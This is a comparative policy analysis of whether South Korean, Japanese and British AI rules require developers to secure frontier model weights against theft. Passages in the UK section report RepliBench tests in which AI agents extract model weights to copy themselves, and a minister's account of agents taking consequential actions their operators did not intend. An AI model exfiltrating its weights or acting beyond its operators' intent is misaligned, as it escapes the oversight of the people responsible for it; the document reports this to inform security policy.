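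The case against is that a company could comply without securing its weights. It could test its model for dangerous abilities, filter harmful requests, monitor users and report all this to the minister. It would then have identified, assessed and mitigated risks, and nothing in Article 32 or the Draft Notice's definitions would require it to encrypt the weights or limit who can copy them. The factory comparison is also weaker than it looks, because fire directly endangers the workers, while a theft of weights endangers people only if somebody later misuses the copy. A legislature could reasonably leave that kind of danger to criminal and cybersecurity law.

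The ministry's approach supports this narrower reading. Bae, Kim & Lee describe the safety obligations as "minimum duties", and Baker Botts writes that the 2025 drafts complement existing security laws while extending to non-technical risks such as bias, misuse and autonomy. "Misuse" could include misuse by a thief, but the ministry seems to leave security to other laws. Courts also tend to interpret a rule narrowly when breaking it can lead to a penalty, and a company could fairly complain if it learned only after a theft that its duty to "mitigate" risks had required it to encrypt its model weights.

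The text supports the narrower reading better. Article 32 probably requires a developer to consider theft when ignoring it would be unreasonable, and the minister could criticise an assessment that left it out. But a developer could comply by considering theft and deciding that its present security was good enough, even if the weights were badly protected. Under the test from the first section, a duty to secure weights is therefore not a necessary implication of Article 32.

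The ministry could require companies to protect models against unauthorised access without new legislation. Article 32(3) lets it decide how companies must mitigate risk, so one clear sentence in a notice, listing such protection as a required method, would create the duty for the models Article 32 covers. A company might argue that this exceeded the Act, but it would be a fairly natural way to carry out a duty to mitigate risk.

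Developers must submit their Article 32 results to the minister, but they have to describe their weight security only if it is part of how they complied with the article. According to Baker Botts, the 2025 draft required a first submission three months after confirmation that the AI was covered, another within a month of major changes or new risks, and one every year. This schedule would at least give the ministry regular opportunities to ask about theft.

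### The models that fall below 10^26

Even a clear duty to protect weights would not cover many frontier models if it used the Decree's threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Article 32 therefore does not cover some of the world's most capable models, regardless of how much damage a thief could do with them.

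The Draft Notice could bring a few of these models under Article 32 because it counts compute used for data pre-processing and fine-tuning, which a company may leave out of its own figure. A model just below the threshold by the developer's count might therefore be above it by the ministry's. Models far below the threshold would still be exempt. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, for example, would ordinarily come under the EU's duty of adequate protection but not under Article 32.

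A compute threshold is useful because developers can estimate before training whether a model will exceed it. But better methods let companies make equally capable models with less compute, so the threshold gradually stops identifying the frontier. The Decree's other two conditions cannot correct this, because they can only exempt models above 10^26 and cannot add dangerous models below it.

### Foreign developers and military AI

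According to Baker Botts, the Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. An American developer that sells a model in Seoul therefore has to comply with Article 32 if the model meets the three conditions, even if all of its servers are in the United States.

A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea may also have to appoint a domestic representative, who deals with the government on its behalf. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives three thresholds, and the company needs to meet only one of them:

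- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order. None of these thresholds depends on compute, so a company covered by Article 32 may not have to appoint a representative. For example, a laboratory with few customers that trained a model using 10^26 floating-point operations might have duties under Article 32 but no representative in South Korea whom the ministry could contact about them.

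Article 4 of the Act excludes AI that is developed and used solely for national defence or national security, as the Decree specifies. The Act therefore adds no protection for the weights of a purely military model, which a state would particularly want to protect and presumably does under its secrecy rules. Because of the word "solely", the exclusion should not apply to a commercial model that the armed forces use if it is also on sale to the public.

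### A small fine and a grace period

The Act's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to notify users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying the minister's order to stop or correct a violation. It does not list failing to mitigate risks under Article 32.

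The ministry could fine a developer over Article 32 only if it found a violation and ordered the company to correct it, and the company disobeyed. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the minister can conduct fact-finding investigations. For weight security, the order would be the difficult step, because the minister could demand better protection only if Article 32 already required it. The company could therefore contest the order by relying on the narrower reading of "mitigate".

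An order to stop a violation may worry a large company more than the $20,000 fine, because it could threaten the company's sales in South Korea, and a public accusation of poor security could drive away customers. A developer that wanted to stay in the market would probably obey a clear order even though it could easily afford the fine.

For now, the ministry is mostly not using these powers. In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) promised a grace period of at least one year for fines. The International Trade Administration says the ministry will also generally defer investigations, except for serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. A theft of weights that injured no one would probably not fall under this exception. As of early December 2026, a developer with weak security was therefore unlikely to face an investigation under the Act, whatever Article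 32 requires.

### The debate over reform

Industry and civil society both criticised the rules before the Act took effect. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the ministry presented the draft Decree. One of their main complaints was that the safety duties covered too few AI systems. Industry representatives replied that regulation would make the country less competitive in AI.

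Kaplan's figures add support to the complaint about coverage, at least for frontier models. The industry argument is harder to apply to weight security, because developers already have strong commercial reasons to stop rivals from stealing an expensive model. A legal duty would therefore partly require what a sensible company does anyway. The extra cost would come mainly from defending against foreign intelligence services, where the public has more to lose than the company.

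The ministry set up a working group in March 2026 to review the Act, with members from universities, industry and civil society. BSA, which is a member, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion, whether Article 32 should apply to models or systems, and which companies should bear the duties. Weight security is not among these questions, although each of them affects weights.

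In August 2026, BSA asked the ministry to postpone the Draft Notice until the group had finished. BSA argued that companies might prepare for duties that the ministry would soon change, that the notice would add another layer of rules with no explanation of how it fitted with the existing guidelines, and that the ministry would be deciding questions the group was still discussing. If the ministry went ahead, BSA wanted more time for the first incident report, no fixed deadline for the last one, and a reporting duty that began only once a company had confirmed an incident.

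The first reason is persuasive for companies near the threshold, which would need to write new procedures and might then have to rewrite them. But Article 32 has applied since January 2026, and without a notice companies have to guess what it requires. The submission does not address this problem. The delay matters less for weight security, because the Draft Notice's definitions would not have required companies to report thefts that caused no harm. A postponement might even help if the ministry used the time to add protection against theft.

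The completed reforms deal with other subjects. The National Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, and the last of those amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a Korean law firm's briefing on the accompanying changes to the Decree, describes measures to help people with poor access to AI and encourage public bodies to buy AI products.

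Companies are also preoccupied with other parts of the Act. By September 2026, 212 of the 461 online enquiries to the ministry's help desk concerned transparency, such as how to label AI-generated content, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. This is unsurprising because almost any company with a chatbot has to think about labels, while only a handful in the world train models with 10^26 FLOPs.

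### State-backed models with public weights

The South Korean government also wants the country to have strong models of its own. The national AI strategy committee's plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and lists "securing AI models" as one of its twelve strategic areas. Here "securing" means obtaining models, not protecting them from theft.

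The government has supported several Korean teams building large models and has favoured open release. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage all published the weights of models they built with this support. For these teams, a duty to protect weights from theft would matter only before release, or for a stronger version that they kept private.

This policy is a further reason to doubt that Article 32 requires developers to guard their weights. If Article 32 treated outsiders' mere possession of weights as a risk that every covered developer had to prevent, it would also forbid the open release of any Korean model that met its three conditions. The government could distinguish release from theft, but it would need to write that distinction into the rules, and neither Article 32 nor the Draft Notice's definitions of risk and incident contain it.

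## Japan: the AI Promotion Act and its guidelines

Japan requires less of AI developers than South Korea, which obliges developers of the largest systems to manage risk. Japan's AI Promotion Act mostly sets out duties for the government and contains no penalties. The accompanying voluntary guidelines encourage companies to keep AI secure. In November 2026 the government outlined amendments that would create binding safety duties, but these were not yet law in early December.

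### An Act addressed mainly to the government

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. Its 28 articles set out basic principles, measures to support AI research and use, a national plan, and an AI Strategic Headquarters made up of the prime minister and the rest of the cabinet. The government's English translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, 2025) never mentions model weights and sets no compute threshold. The Act's definition of AI technology covers both frontier models and spam filters.

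Article 3(4), one of the basic principles, is the only provision that mentions leaks. It warns that developing or using AI for wrong purposes or by inappropriate methods could facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and it calls for transparency and "other necessary measures". The list does not include leaks of the model itself, though it ends with a general reference to other harm to citizens' daily lives, rights and interests, which could include fraud committed with a stolen model. The paragraph does not specify who must take the necessary measures or what they are. Article 3(4) and Article 3(2), which describes AI as important for national security, could help to justify a later rule on weight security, but neither requires developers to secure weights.

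Under Article 6, universities and other research institutes are to "endeavor" to carry out AI research, spread the results, train experts and cooperate with government policy. If anything, spreading results conflicts with keeping weights secret. Article 12 commits the government to widening access to large computing facilities and datasets but attaches no security conditions to that access.

Article 13 requires the government to establish guidelines that follow international norms and to take other measures to ensure that people develop and use AI appropriately. The article does not oblige companies to follow the guidelines.

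A developer in Tokyo could therefore keep the weights of a frontier model on a poorly protected server without breaching any of these articles. The Act would not require the developer to publish a description of its security, or to tell anyone if someone copied the weights.

### Could Article 7 make a security measure binding?

*日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers, describes Article 7 as effectively the only article addressed to companies. The article covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, and anyone who uses AI in business. They are to "endeavor" to become more efficient through AI, but they "must cooperate" with government measures. The stronger wording on cooperation looks deliberate, because research institutes under Article 6 and citizens under Article 8 only have to endeavor to cooperate.

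This wording supports the best argument that Japan could already require frontier developers to protect their model weights. Under this argument, if the government issued a guideline under Article 13 telling developers to encrypt their weights, they would have to do so, because the guideline would be a government measure and companies must cooperate with government measures.

Article 7 does create a legal duty to cooperate, but cooperating with a guideline does not mean carrying out every item in it. If a guideline only invites companies to act, a company that considers the invitation and declines has arguably cooperated. The stated aim of the existing Article 13 guideline is to encourage "voluntary and proactive efforts", and Article 7 does not change that. Article 10 requires the government to take whatever legislative measures its AI policy needs, which would have little purpose if ministries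 could create new duties by issuing guidelines.

The government does not seem to regard Article 7 as sufficient. A Cabinet Office working group reported in November 2026 that some companies had refused to cooperate with government enquiries under the Act, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). In response, the group proposed new legal powers with penalties.

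As of early December 2026, no security measure with mandatory wording existed under the Act. Such a measure would strengthen the argument that Article 7 obliges developers to protect their weights, although nobody could fine a developer for refusing.

### Guidance, advice and the naming of companies

Article 16 is the government's main tool for dealing with companies. It requires the government to collect information on AI trends and analyse cases in which people infringed citizens' rights by misusing AI. Based on its findings, the government gives companies and others guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures".

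Under Article 16, the government bases guidance on its studies, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The text does not mention violations or publishing companies' names. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, by the lawyer Akira Komatsu, describes Article 16 more like an enforcement provision. It says the government may give guidance to a company that violates its obligations, and may also publish the company's name if it considers this necessary.

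Komatsu may still be right that the government can publish a company's name, because "other necessary measures" is broad enough to include doing so. A company could object that such a damaging step needs clearer authority. This makes little difference to weight security, because a developer with weak security has not violated the Act, and even on Komatsu's reading the government would have no violation to publicise. It could study the subject and advise developers to improve their security.

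Members of the working group also raised problems with Article 16 at their first meeting, in October 2026. One said its voluntary system of gathering information worked in some areas and not in others, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Another pointed out that the article presupposes an actual infringement of rights, and asked whether the government could demand reports when there was only a danger of infringement. A theft of weights creates this situation, since months may pass before anyone uses the copy to cause harm.

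### What the guidelines ask of developers

The government has filled in the Act with two sets of guidelines and two successive national plans.

| Document | Adopted by | Standing | Does it deal with weight security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness guideline, 19 December 2025 | AI Strategic Headquarters, under Article 13 | Voluntary | No, only with security in general |
| First AI Basic Plan, 23 December 2025 | Cabinet, under Article 18 | Guides government policy | No specific measure, but it includes a study of AI security |
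| AI Business Guidelines, version 1.2, 31 March 2026 | Two ministries | Voluntary | Indirectly, through an international code |
| Second AI Basic Plan, 14 July 2026 | Cabinet, under Article 18 | Guides government policy | No; the draft mentions weights only to define open-weight models |

The first of these is the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). It applies to both foreign and Japanese companies and lists ten elements of appropriate AI, including security. Under the guideline, companies should reduce risks such as "unanticipated AI behavior or shutdowns caused by malicious manipulation". This example describes interference with a model rather than theft of its weights, which would leave the model running as before.

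The guideline then sets out five matters for developers and other businesses: governance, transparency, safety, business continuity and the treatment of data owners. Under safety, they should assess the risk that criminals will misuse AI for cyberattacks or fraud. The guideline does not recommend that they consider misuse by someone who steals the model, though a careful developer would. Research institutes need to address the five matters only when they provide their AI to third parties, so the advice does not cover a finished model that they have not yet released.

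By design, the guideline sets no single standard for what is appropriate. Each organisation decides what suits its own AI and its role in society. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, supported this approach in its comments on the draft (2025), but objected that a consultation of about one week was too short for the government to learn what industry thought.

The AI Business Guidelines come closer to covering weights. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry created them in 2024 by merging three older sets of guidelines. The 2025 edition, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）*, asks businesses to maintain the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems through measures that are reasonable given the technology of the time. Confidentiality means keeping information from unauthorized people, so it includes protecting weights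 from theft. The ministries describe the whole document as non-binding and warn only that a company may lose business if society judges its efforts to be poor. If the request were binding, it would be a security duty with a flexible standard, similar to the EU's "adequate" cybersecurity.

Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026. Its annex for developers has a part on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, according to the ministries' summary, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026). That voluntary code, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023, suggests securing model weights. The ministries wanted the new version to deal with AI agents and robots, give more concrete examples of risks, clarify ambiguous terms and stay manageable for small organisations, according to 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026). Weight theft does not seem to have prompted the update.

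A more technical document, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' "Guidelines for Technical Measures to Ensure AI Security", was also due in March 2026. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), it would give developers and providers examples of protective measures. Such examples can help companies that already want to protect their weights, but they put no pressure on others to do so.

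### The Basic Plans

Article 18 requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. The first plan was meant to speed up the use of "trustworthy AI" because Japan was falling behind in development and investment, according to a summary by Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). When ministers approved the draft on 19 December 2025, the minister for internal affairs said his ministry's tasks included studying how to keep AI secure (AI Strategic Headquarters minutes, 2025). Such a plan commits ministries to act but does not regulate companies.

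The government replaced the plan after about six months because the technology was changing so quickly. The draft of the second plan, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), discusses security at much greater length. It covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, terrorism and dependence on foreign suppliers, and it promises to reduce the risk that the trade secrets and other sensitive data that companies feed into AI will leak abroad. Weights appear only in a footnote, which defines an "open-weight" model as one whose trained weights are public.

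The footnote is there because the plan promotes open models. The government wants Japan to become a centre for trustworthy AI, with an ecosystem that includes open-source and open-weight models. Japan could still require companies to protect the models they keep closed, as the EU does. However, the draft treats access to weights as a benefit for industry and does not discuss what might happen if someone stole them.

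### The Japan AI Safety Institute

Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations set up the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and its factsheet says it supports the government's work on AI safety. The institute gathers information, works with similar institutes abroad and publishes guides, including one on evaluating AI safety and one on testing a system by attacking it.

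The AI Promotion Act does not mention the institute, so it gives the institute no power to inspect a developer's servers, demand a description of its security or order improvements. The institute can evaluate a model only if the developer cooperates or the model is already available.

In December 2025, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for Japan's institute to be made much stronger, with the British institute as the benchmark, in an urgent proposal on its functions (2025). The committee wanted AI companies around the world to commission Japan's institute to evaluate frontier models before release, and the institute to hire more cybersecurity experts. The proposal still relied on agreements with developers. It focused on what models can do, and an evaluator can assess a model's hacking ability without finding out who has access to its weights.

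### The response to AI hacking in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos raised fears that AI would make cyberattacks much easier. The Japanese government wrote the second Basic Plan with models of this kind in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The draft plan also refers to a package of cybersecurity measures called Project YATA-Shield. Under this package, the government is to:

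- warn operators of critical infrastructure to strengthen their defences, starting with measures in finance;
- use advanced AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own important systems;
- alert software suppliers so that they find and fix flaws sooner;
- train more security staff;
- work more closely with foreign governments and AI developers;
- have the Japan AI Safety Institute collect information on the hacking abilities of AI models and evaluate them.

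These measures protect banks, power companies and ministries from attackers who use AI, but they neither require nor recommend that developers protect their models from theft. A group that stole a model with strong hacking capabilities could use it against the same banks and power companies. Better defences at those companies would limit the damage but would not make the theft less likely.

The draft plan commits the government to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act and related rules in response to the risks of advanced AI, and these reviews could lead to further measures. The Act also has its own review clause, Article 2 of its supplementary provisions, which requires the government to consider international trends and social and economic changes and to take any measures it finds necessary. The clause sets no deadline, but the government began a formal review little more than a year after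 the Act took full effect.

### Why Japan chose light regulation

When the government wrote the Act, it was worried that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many citizens were anxious about the technology. According to a summary in the Cabinet Office's progress report to ministers (2025), the Act was meant to encourage innovation while responding to risks together with the criminal code and industry-specific laws. The aim was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

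The two ministries give further reasons in their 2025 guidelines for preferring to set goals and let companies work out how to meet them. Japan's workforce is shrinking, and people hope AI will help make up for this. Legislation takes time and may be out of date when it arrives, and detailed rules about what companies must do could hold back innovation.

These objections are reasonable against a detailed list of security controls, because attacks and defences change quickly. They are less persuasive against a short duty to take reasonable security measures. The ministries' own wording on confidentiality allows for changes in technology, and the same wording would be just as adaptable in a statute.

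Critics on the working group identified a gap in the government's other argument, that it could rely on existing laws. One member noted that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, such as when a bank or hospital uses AI. This leaves model development and testing without rules. Weights are already worth stealing at that stage, and the developer may not yet have a customer in any regulated industry.

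AI companies disagree about what should change. When the working group consulted six of them in November 2026, Anthropic's Japanese branch called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient. It supported clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers only, including reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. Google advised against rigid regulation and opposed any duties that would apply before a company offers its AI to users. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the government to require only the reports it needed and to apply the rules equally to foreign services, so that domestic companies would not be the only ones burdened by them.

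Google's position would be the hardest to reconcile with a duty to secure weights, because such a duty is most useful before a model is released. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, Anthropic's proposals would give the government more information about developers but might not set a minimum level of security.

### The amendments outlined in November 2026

On 18 November 2026 the working group set out the main points of a new law:

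- Providers of highly capable AI would have to take measures to ensure safety.
- They would have to report serious harm, and the government could demand information from them.
- The government could recommend safety measures and order companies to take them.
- Companies that broke the reporting duty or disobeyed an order would face penalties.
- The Japan AI Safety Institute would have a larger role.

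The government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill along these lines on 27 November (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026). Companies could face inspections and fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals up to a year in prison, according to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026). The maximum fine would be roughly 30 times South Korea's.

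The working group chose what it called "indirect" penalties. A company that neglected safety would risk punishment only if it then failed to do what the government asked.

The outline covers AI that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or explosives, and AI that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. It selects models by capability and gives no compute figure. At the first meeting, a member had argued that developers would need less compute over time and that the law should also measure what models can do. A capability test could include capable models below 10^26 FLOPs, which Article 32 of South Korea's Act leaves out. The outline also includes foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan.

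The new safety duty might not require developers to secure their weights. The outline does not mention theft. It refers to measures to ensure safety from the risks of AI, which resembles the Korean duty to mitigate risk, and a company might comply with either duty without protecting its weights. But the Japanese proposal focuses more on misuse by attackers, who could obtain a dangerous model by stealing it, so the government could argue that a recommendation or an order may include weight security. The bill could settle the question more reliably by addressing weight security explicitly.

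Unreleased models are another problem, as in South Korea, because the outline applies to companies that provide services using AI. At its second meeting, the group had left open how far the law should regulate research and development as well as services. If the bill covers only AI already in use in Japan, developers will have no duty under it during the weeks or months between the end of training and launch.

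The reporting duty would probably not cover a theft that had harmed nobody, because companies would have to report only serious harm that had occurred. The working group wanted the government's power to demand information to apply also when serious harm might occur. Officials could then require the developer of a stolen dangerous model to answer questions, but only after hearing of the theft from someone else.

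## United Kingdom: voluntary agreements and the AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom had no law on frontier AI in early December 2026, and its ministers were arguing that no country could usefully pass one alone. It relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models with the developers' consent. British guidance specifically recommends that developers protect model weights, but it is voluntary.

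### How the promised AI bill disappeared

Before the July 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, Labour said in the King's Speech that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. (In a King's Speech, the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation at the start of a session of Parliament.) Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, contrasts the election pledge with this more tentative wording. Neither statement mentioned weights, but a law for a handful of frontier developers would have been an obvious place to require them to secure their weights.

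Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the planned AI law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. In June 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill by at least a year. They had been working on a short bill that would have required companies to hand over large models for AISI to test, but now wanted a broader one that also covered the use of copyrighted material. As the newspaper described it, the short bill was about testing, so it might not have required developers to secure model weights.

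The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill. The Prime Minister's Office's briefing notes, *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), list 37 bills and draft bills, none of them on AI. The government did not introduce a British AI bill in 2026, although several websites describe one. The speech did include the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as energy and health. It also included a bill to reduce "the burden of unnecessary regulation", which suggests that ministers were reluctant to impose new rules on companies.

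Andy Burnham later replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. In September his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that several AI agents had taken consequential actions over the summer that their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such cases. In October, Narayan promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that "we will legislate wherever necessary", but the measures he announced that day were more modest: the government would use AI to find flaws in its own systems, plan for serious incidents involving agents, and consider strengthening the cyber bill.

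Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. It did table an AI amendment to the cyber bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment as a broad power over AI companies anywhere in the world. The bill was still before Parliament in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

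### The government's position in early December 2026

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the House of Commons' other committees. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). According to a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), Burnham read out AISI's warning that developers already use AI to help create new models and that this appears to be speeding up their progress.

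Burnham responded by proposing an international agreement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists the four guardrails in his proposed "Manchester Compact":

- human intervention when AI goes wrong;
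- disclosure of risks and reporting of incidents;
- independent safety checks;
- safeguards against misuse.

Two days after Burnham's evidence, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. The original statement was an appeal to other governments, although the report could be read as saying that a British law will follow once other countries agree. A minister soon made a British law sound less likely.

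That minister was Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, who spoke to the BBC on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that he rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He also thought that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away. He objected to Britain acting alone, which does not rule out a law that many countries pass together.

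Weight security could fit under the fourth of Burnham's guardrails, since a thief can strip a stolen model of its refusals and then misuse it. But the phrase "safeguards against misuse" is general enough that it may not cover theft. In November, Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether Britain's G20 priorities would include the cybersecurity of AI systems and models. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office, spoke of cooperation on "both opportunities and risks" and promised details after the G20 summit in Miami (Collins and Elmore 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). AISI is due to propose standards before that summit. They may cover weights, but they will be a basis for discussion between governments and will not bind developers in the UK.

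### What AISI can and cannot do

The government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, more than 100 technical specialists work there. They study what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work, and what might go wrong.

AISI has expertise but no legal authority over developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs from three parties, says that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation has made its work possible. The committee warns that a company can still refuse AISI early access to a model, keep quiet about an incident, or carry on as before when the two disagree about a model's safety.

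If AISI discovered that a developer kept its weights on a poorly protected server, it could advise the company, alert ministers or refuse to work with it. But it could not order the company to encrypt the weights or fine it for refusing, and it has no right to enter a data centre to check whether anything had changed.

On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. By then AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The word "retain" suggests that ministers had thought AISI might lose access. The US government's involvement suggests that a developer's consent may not always be enough for AISI to test a model.

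Like the Japanese institute, AISI learns little from testing a model about how the developer stores it. But its results help those who guard weights, because they show what an attacker could do with AI. According to Narayan, AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is more than a fivefold increase per year. The most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools have since broken AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. A criminal gang using models like these may get past defences that would have stopped it in 2024.

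RepliBench (2025), a set of AISI tests, measures whether an AI agent could copy itself to other computers. In some of the tasks, the agent must extract a model's weights from a server. The best models of early 2025 could do this when the server had only simple protection, although they struggled with other steps, such as passing identity checks to rent computers. These results support the EU code's decision to count AI models among the insiders who might steal weights. Developers can use the results to understand the threat, but are not obliged to act on them.

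AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and advises British organisations on security. The joint work that the Cabinet Office described in October concerns how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A stolen or escaped model could cause such harm, so the planning may help after a theft, when it would be too late to protect the weights.

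### The memoranda with AI companies

The government has signed public memoranda of understanding with several developers, including Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. They broadly cover the use of AI in public services, economic growth and AI security research. They are voluntary statements of intent, not contracts, so neither side could sue the other for breaking its promises.

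A company's promise in a memorandum to guard model weights would therefore be voluntary, however firmly worded. If the company broke it, ministers could complain or end the partnership, but a court could not order the company to improve its security.

This kind of cooperation may still suit weight security better than it suits other subjects. A developer has good reason not to publish the weak points in its defences, but it might discuss them in confidence with government specialists who understand state hacking. Those specialists could share warnings that they would not make public. But outsiders cannot tell whether these conversations take place or whether anything changes afterwards. A published framework, like the one California requires, at least gives them a text to judge a company against.

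Parliament could also make developers' voluntary security promises to AISI legally enforceable without writing a security standard itself, much as California's SB 53 holds developers to their published frameworks. Kyle's 2024 plan would have done part of this by making the agreements on testing binding. Companies could still respond to such a law by promising less.

### Guidance that names model weights

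British guidance on securing model weights dates back to October 2023, when the government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* just before hosting an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The paper described nine areas that a frontier developer's safety policy might cover, one of which was security controls, expressly including measures to secure model weights. The government offered the paper as a reference for companies writing such policies and made none of the practices compulsory.

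A month later, the NCSC and its American counterpart published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from other countries endorsed. The guidelines, which are also advisory, point out that an attacker can obtain a model by acquiring its weights or by querying it many times and using the answers to reconstruct how it behaves. They recommend that developers protect against both, with ordinary security measures around the weights file and limits on how people can query the model.

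The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, contains the most specific British wording on protecting model weights. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under the fifth, on identifying, tracking and protecting assets, developers should apply proportionate protections to model weights that could be confidential. Under the sixth, they should review who has access to models, data and training systems, and guard against attackers who use a model's public interface to reverse-engineer it.

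For many of these points, the Code uses "shall", a word that would normally create a duty in a statute. Because the Code is voluntary, a company has to do these things only if it wants to claim that it follows the Code.

The provision on weights is not binding, but it otherwise does well on the five questions from the first section. It names weights explicitly, and a developer could not comply while leaving a confidential model unprotected. Its general standard, "proportionate", resembles the EU's "adequate". It applies only where the weights could be confidential, which sensibly excludes models that a developer publishes for anyone to download. If Parliament made this one provision binding and gave a regulator power to enforce it, the UK would have a protection duty.

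Even if the Code were legally binding, its requirement for proportionate security would be vague. The same provision covers a small firm's customer-service model and a frontier model that can hack into banks. A developer might judge proportion by what it would lose if a competitor stole the model, while a government would be more concerned with the harm a thief could do to everyone else, which may be much greater. RAND's security levels avoid some of this uncertainty by specifying which attackers a system should stop, and companies following the EU's code are meant to do the same. If ministers ever gave the Code legal force, they would have to define proportionality in guidance or regulations.

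The government wanted the Code to become an international standard, so it took it to ETSI, a European standards body with members around the world. ETSI published a technical specification based on the Code, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and later a European Standard, EN 304 223. Both keep the Code's 13 principles. A European Standard is not EU law, and a developer has to follow it only if a statute or contract requires it.

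Standards can spread security measures without legislation. A bank or ministry that buys AI could make compliance with EN 304 223 a binding condition of its contract with the developer, and an auditor could check it. This works less well for securing weights than for other parts of the standard, because customers care mainly about their own data and the service's reliability. A bank loses little if somebody copies the developer's model, unless the thief then uses it against the bank.

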